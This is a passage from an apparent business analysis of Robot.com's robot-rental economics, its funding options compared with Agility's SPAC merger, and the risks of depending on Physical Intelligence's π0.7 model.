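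Robot.com needs more money upfront if it rents out its robots, because it has to pay for each one before earning anything from it. Suppose the $3,000 monthly fee includes remote help. Operators would cost 0.3 × 12 × 400 = $1,440 a month, leaving $1,560 for the robot, its maintenance and the model. At that rate, Robot.com would recover the price of a $19,000 robot in about a year, but a $100,000 robot would take more than five. A hundred of the more expensive robots would tie up $10 million. Reducing remote help to 5 percent of the time would leave $2,760 a month and cut the payback period for a $100,000 robot to about three years, so better autonomy would help Robot.com's finances as well as its customers.

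Robot.com should need far less money than Agility, because it buys in much of its technology and has income from delivery and advertising that Agility lacks. Agility used up about $100 million in cash in 2025 and told regulators that its existing funds would not last a year. To raise money, it merged with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a listed shell company. Churchill's shareholders approved the merger on 2 November, as Le Fil Robotique's *Les actionnaires de Churchill Capital XI approuvent la SPAC de 2,5 milliards* (2026) reports, and Agility now trades on the Nasdaq exchange. Crowe expected the merger to raise more than $620 million.

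It may also be a good time to raise money. Unitree's shares closed 460 percent above the offer price on their first day of trading in August. Sankar points out that equipment lenders finance robots even for young companies, often with the robots as collateral, so Robot.com could borrow to pay for part of its fleet instead of selling shares to pay for all of it.

Sodexo is both an investor in Robot.com and a major customer, so if it changed its plans, Robot.com could lose income and a backer at the same time.

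### Dependence on Physical Intelligence

Physical Intelligence was in talks in late October to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, up from $11.5 billion earlier in the year. The Bloomberg sources cited in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) also said that the company had no revenue. If the round succeeds, the company is unlikely to run out of money soon, which would make it a safer supplier than most start-ups.

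If Bloomberg's sources are right, Robot.com was paying Physical Intelligence little or nothing for π0.7 as late as October, four months after it began to sell R-noid commercially. Investors who pay $20 billion will expect Physical Intelligence to start charging. For illustration, a charge of $2 per robot-hour would come to $800 a month for a robot that works 400 hours. At half human speed, it would add $4 to the cost of each human-equivalent hour, more than the entire saving over a human packer in the basic example. Robot.com would have to absorb the charge or pass it on to customers.

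Physical Intelligence could also change its priorities. A company that sells to everyone through its API has less reason to fix a problem that one customer has with paper bags, and an update that works better on most robots could work worse on R-noid. Customers therefore have reason to ask whether Robot.com can keep using an older version of the model, and for how long.

Robot.com has alternatives to Physical Intelligence. Skild AI, which investors valued at $14 billion in January, also develops software for other companies' robots and reported in September that its annualized revenue had passed $100 million. The Chinese AI laboratories DeepSeek and Moonshot are also entering the field, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some American customers might object, however, to a Chinese model receiving images from inside their buildings.

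Changing AI supplier would be a large project, but Robot.com would keep the same robot body and could reuse its recordings from customers' sites if its contract with Physical Intelligence allows it. It would have to fine-tune the new model on those recordings and test every task at every site before the robots went back to work.
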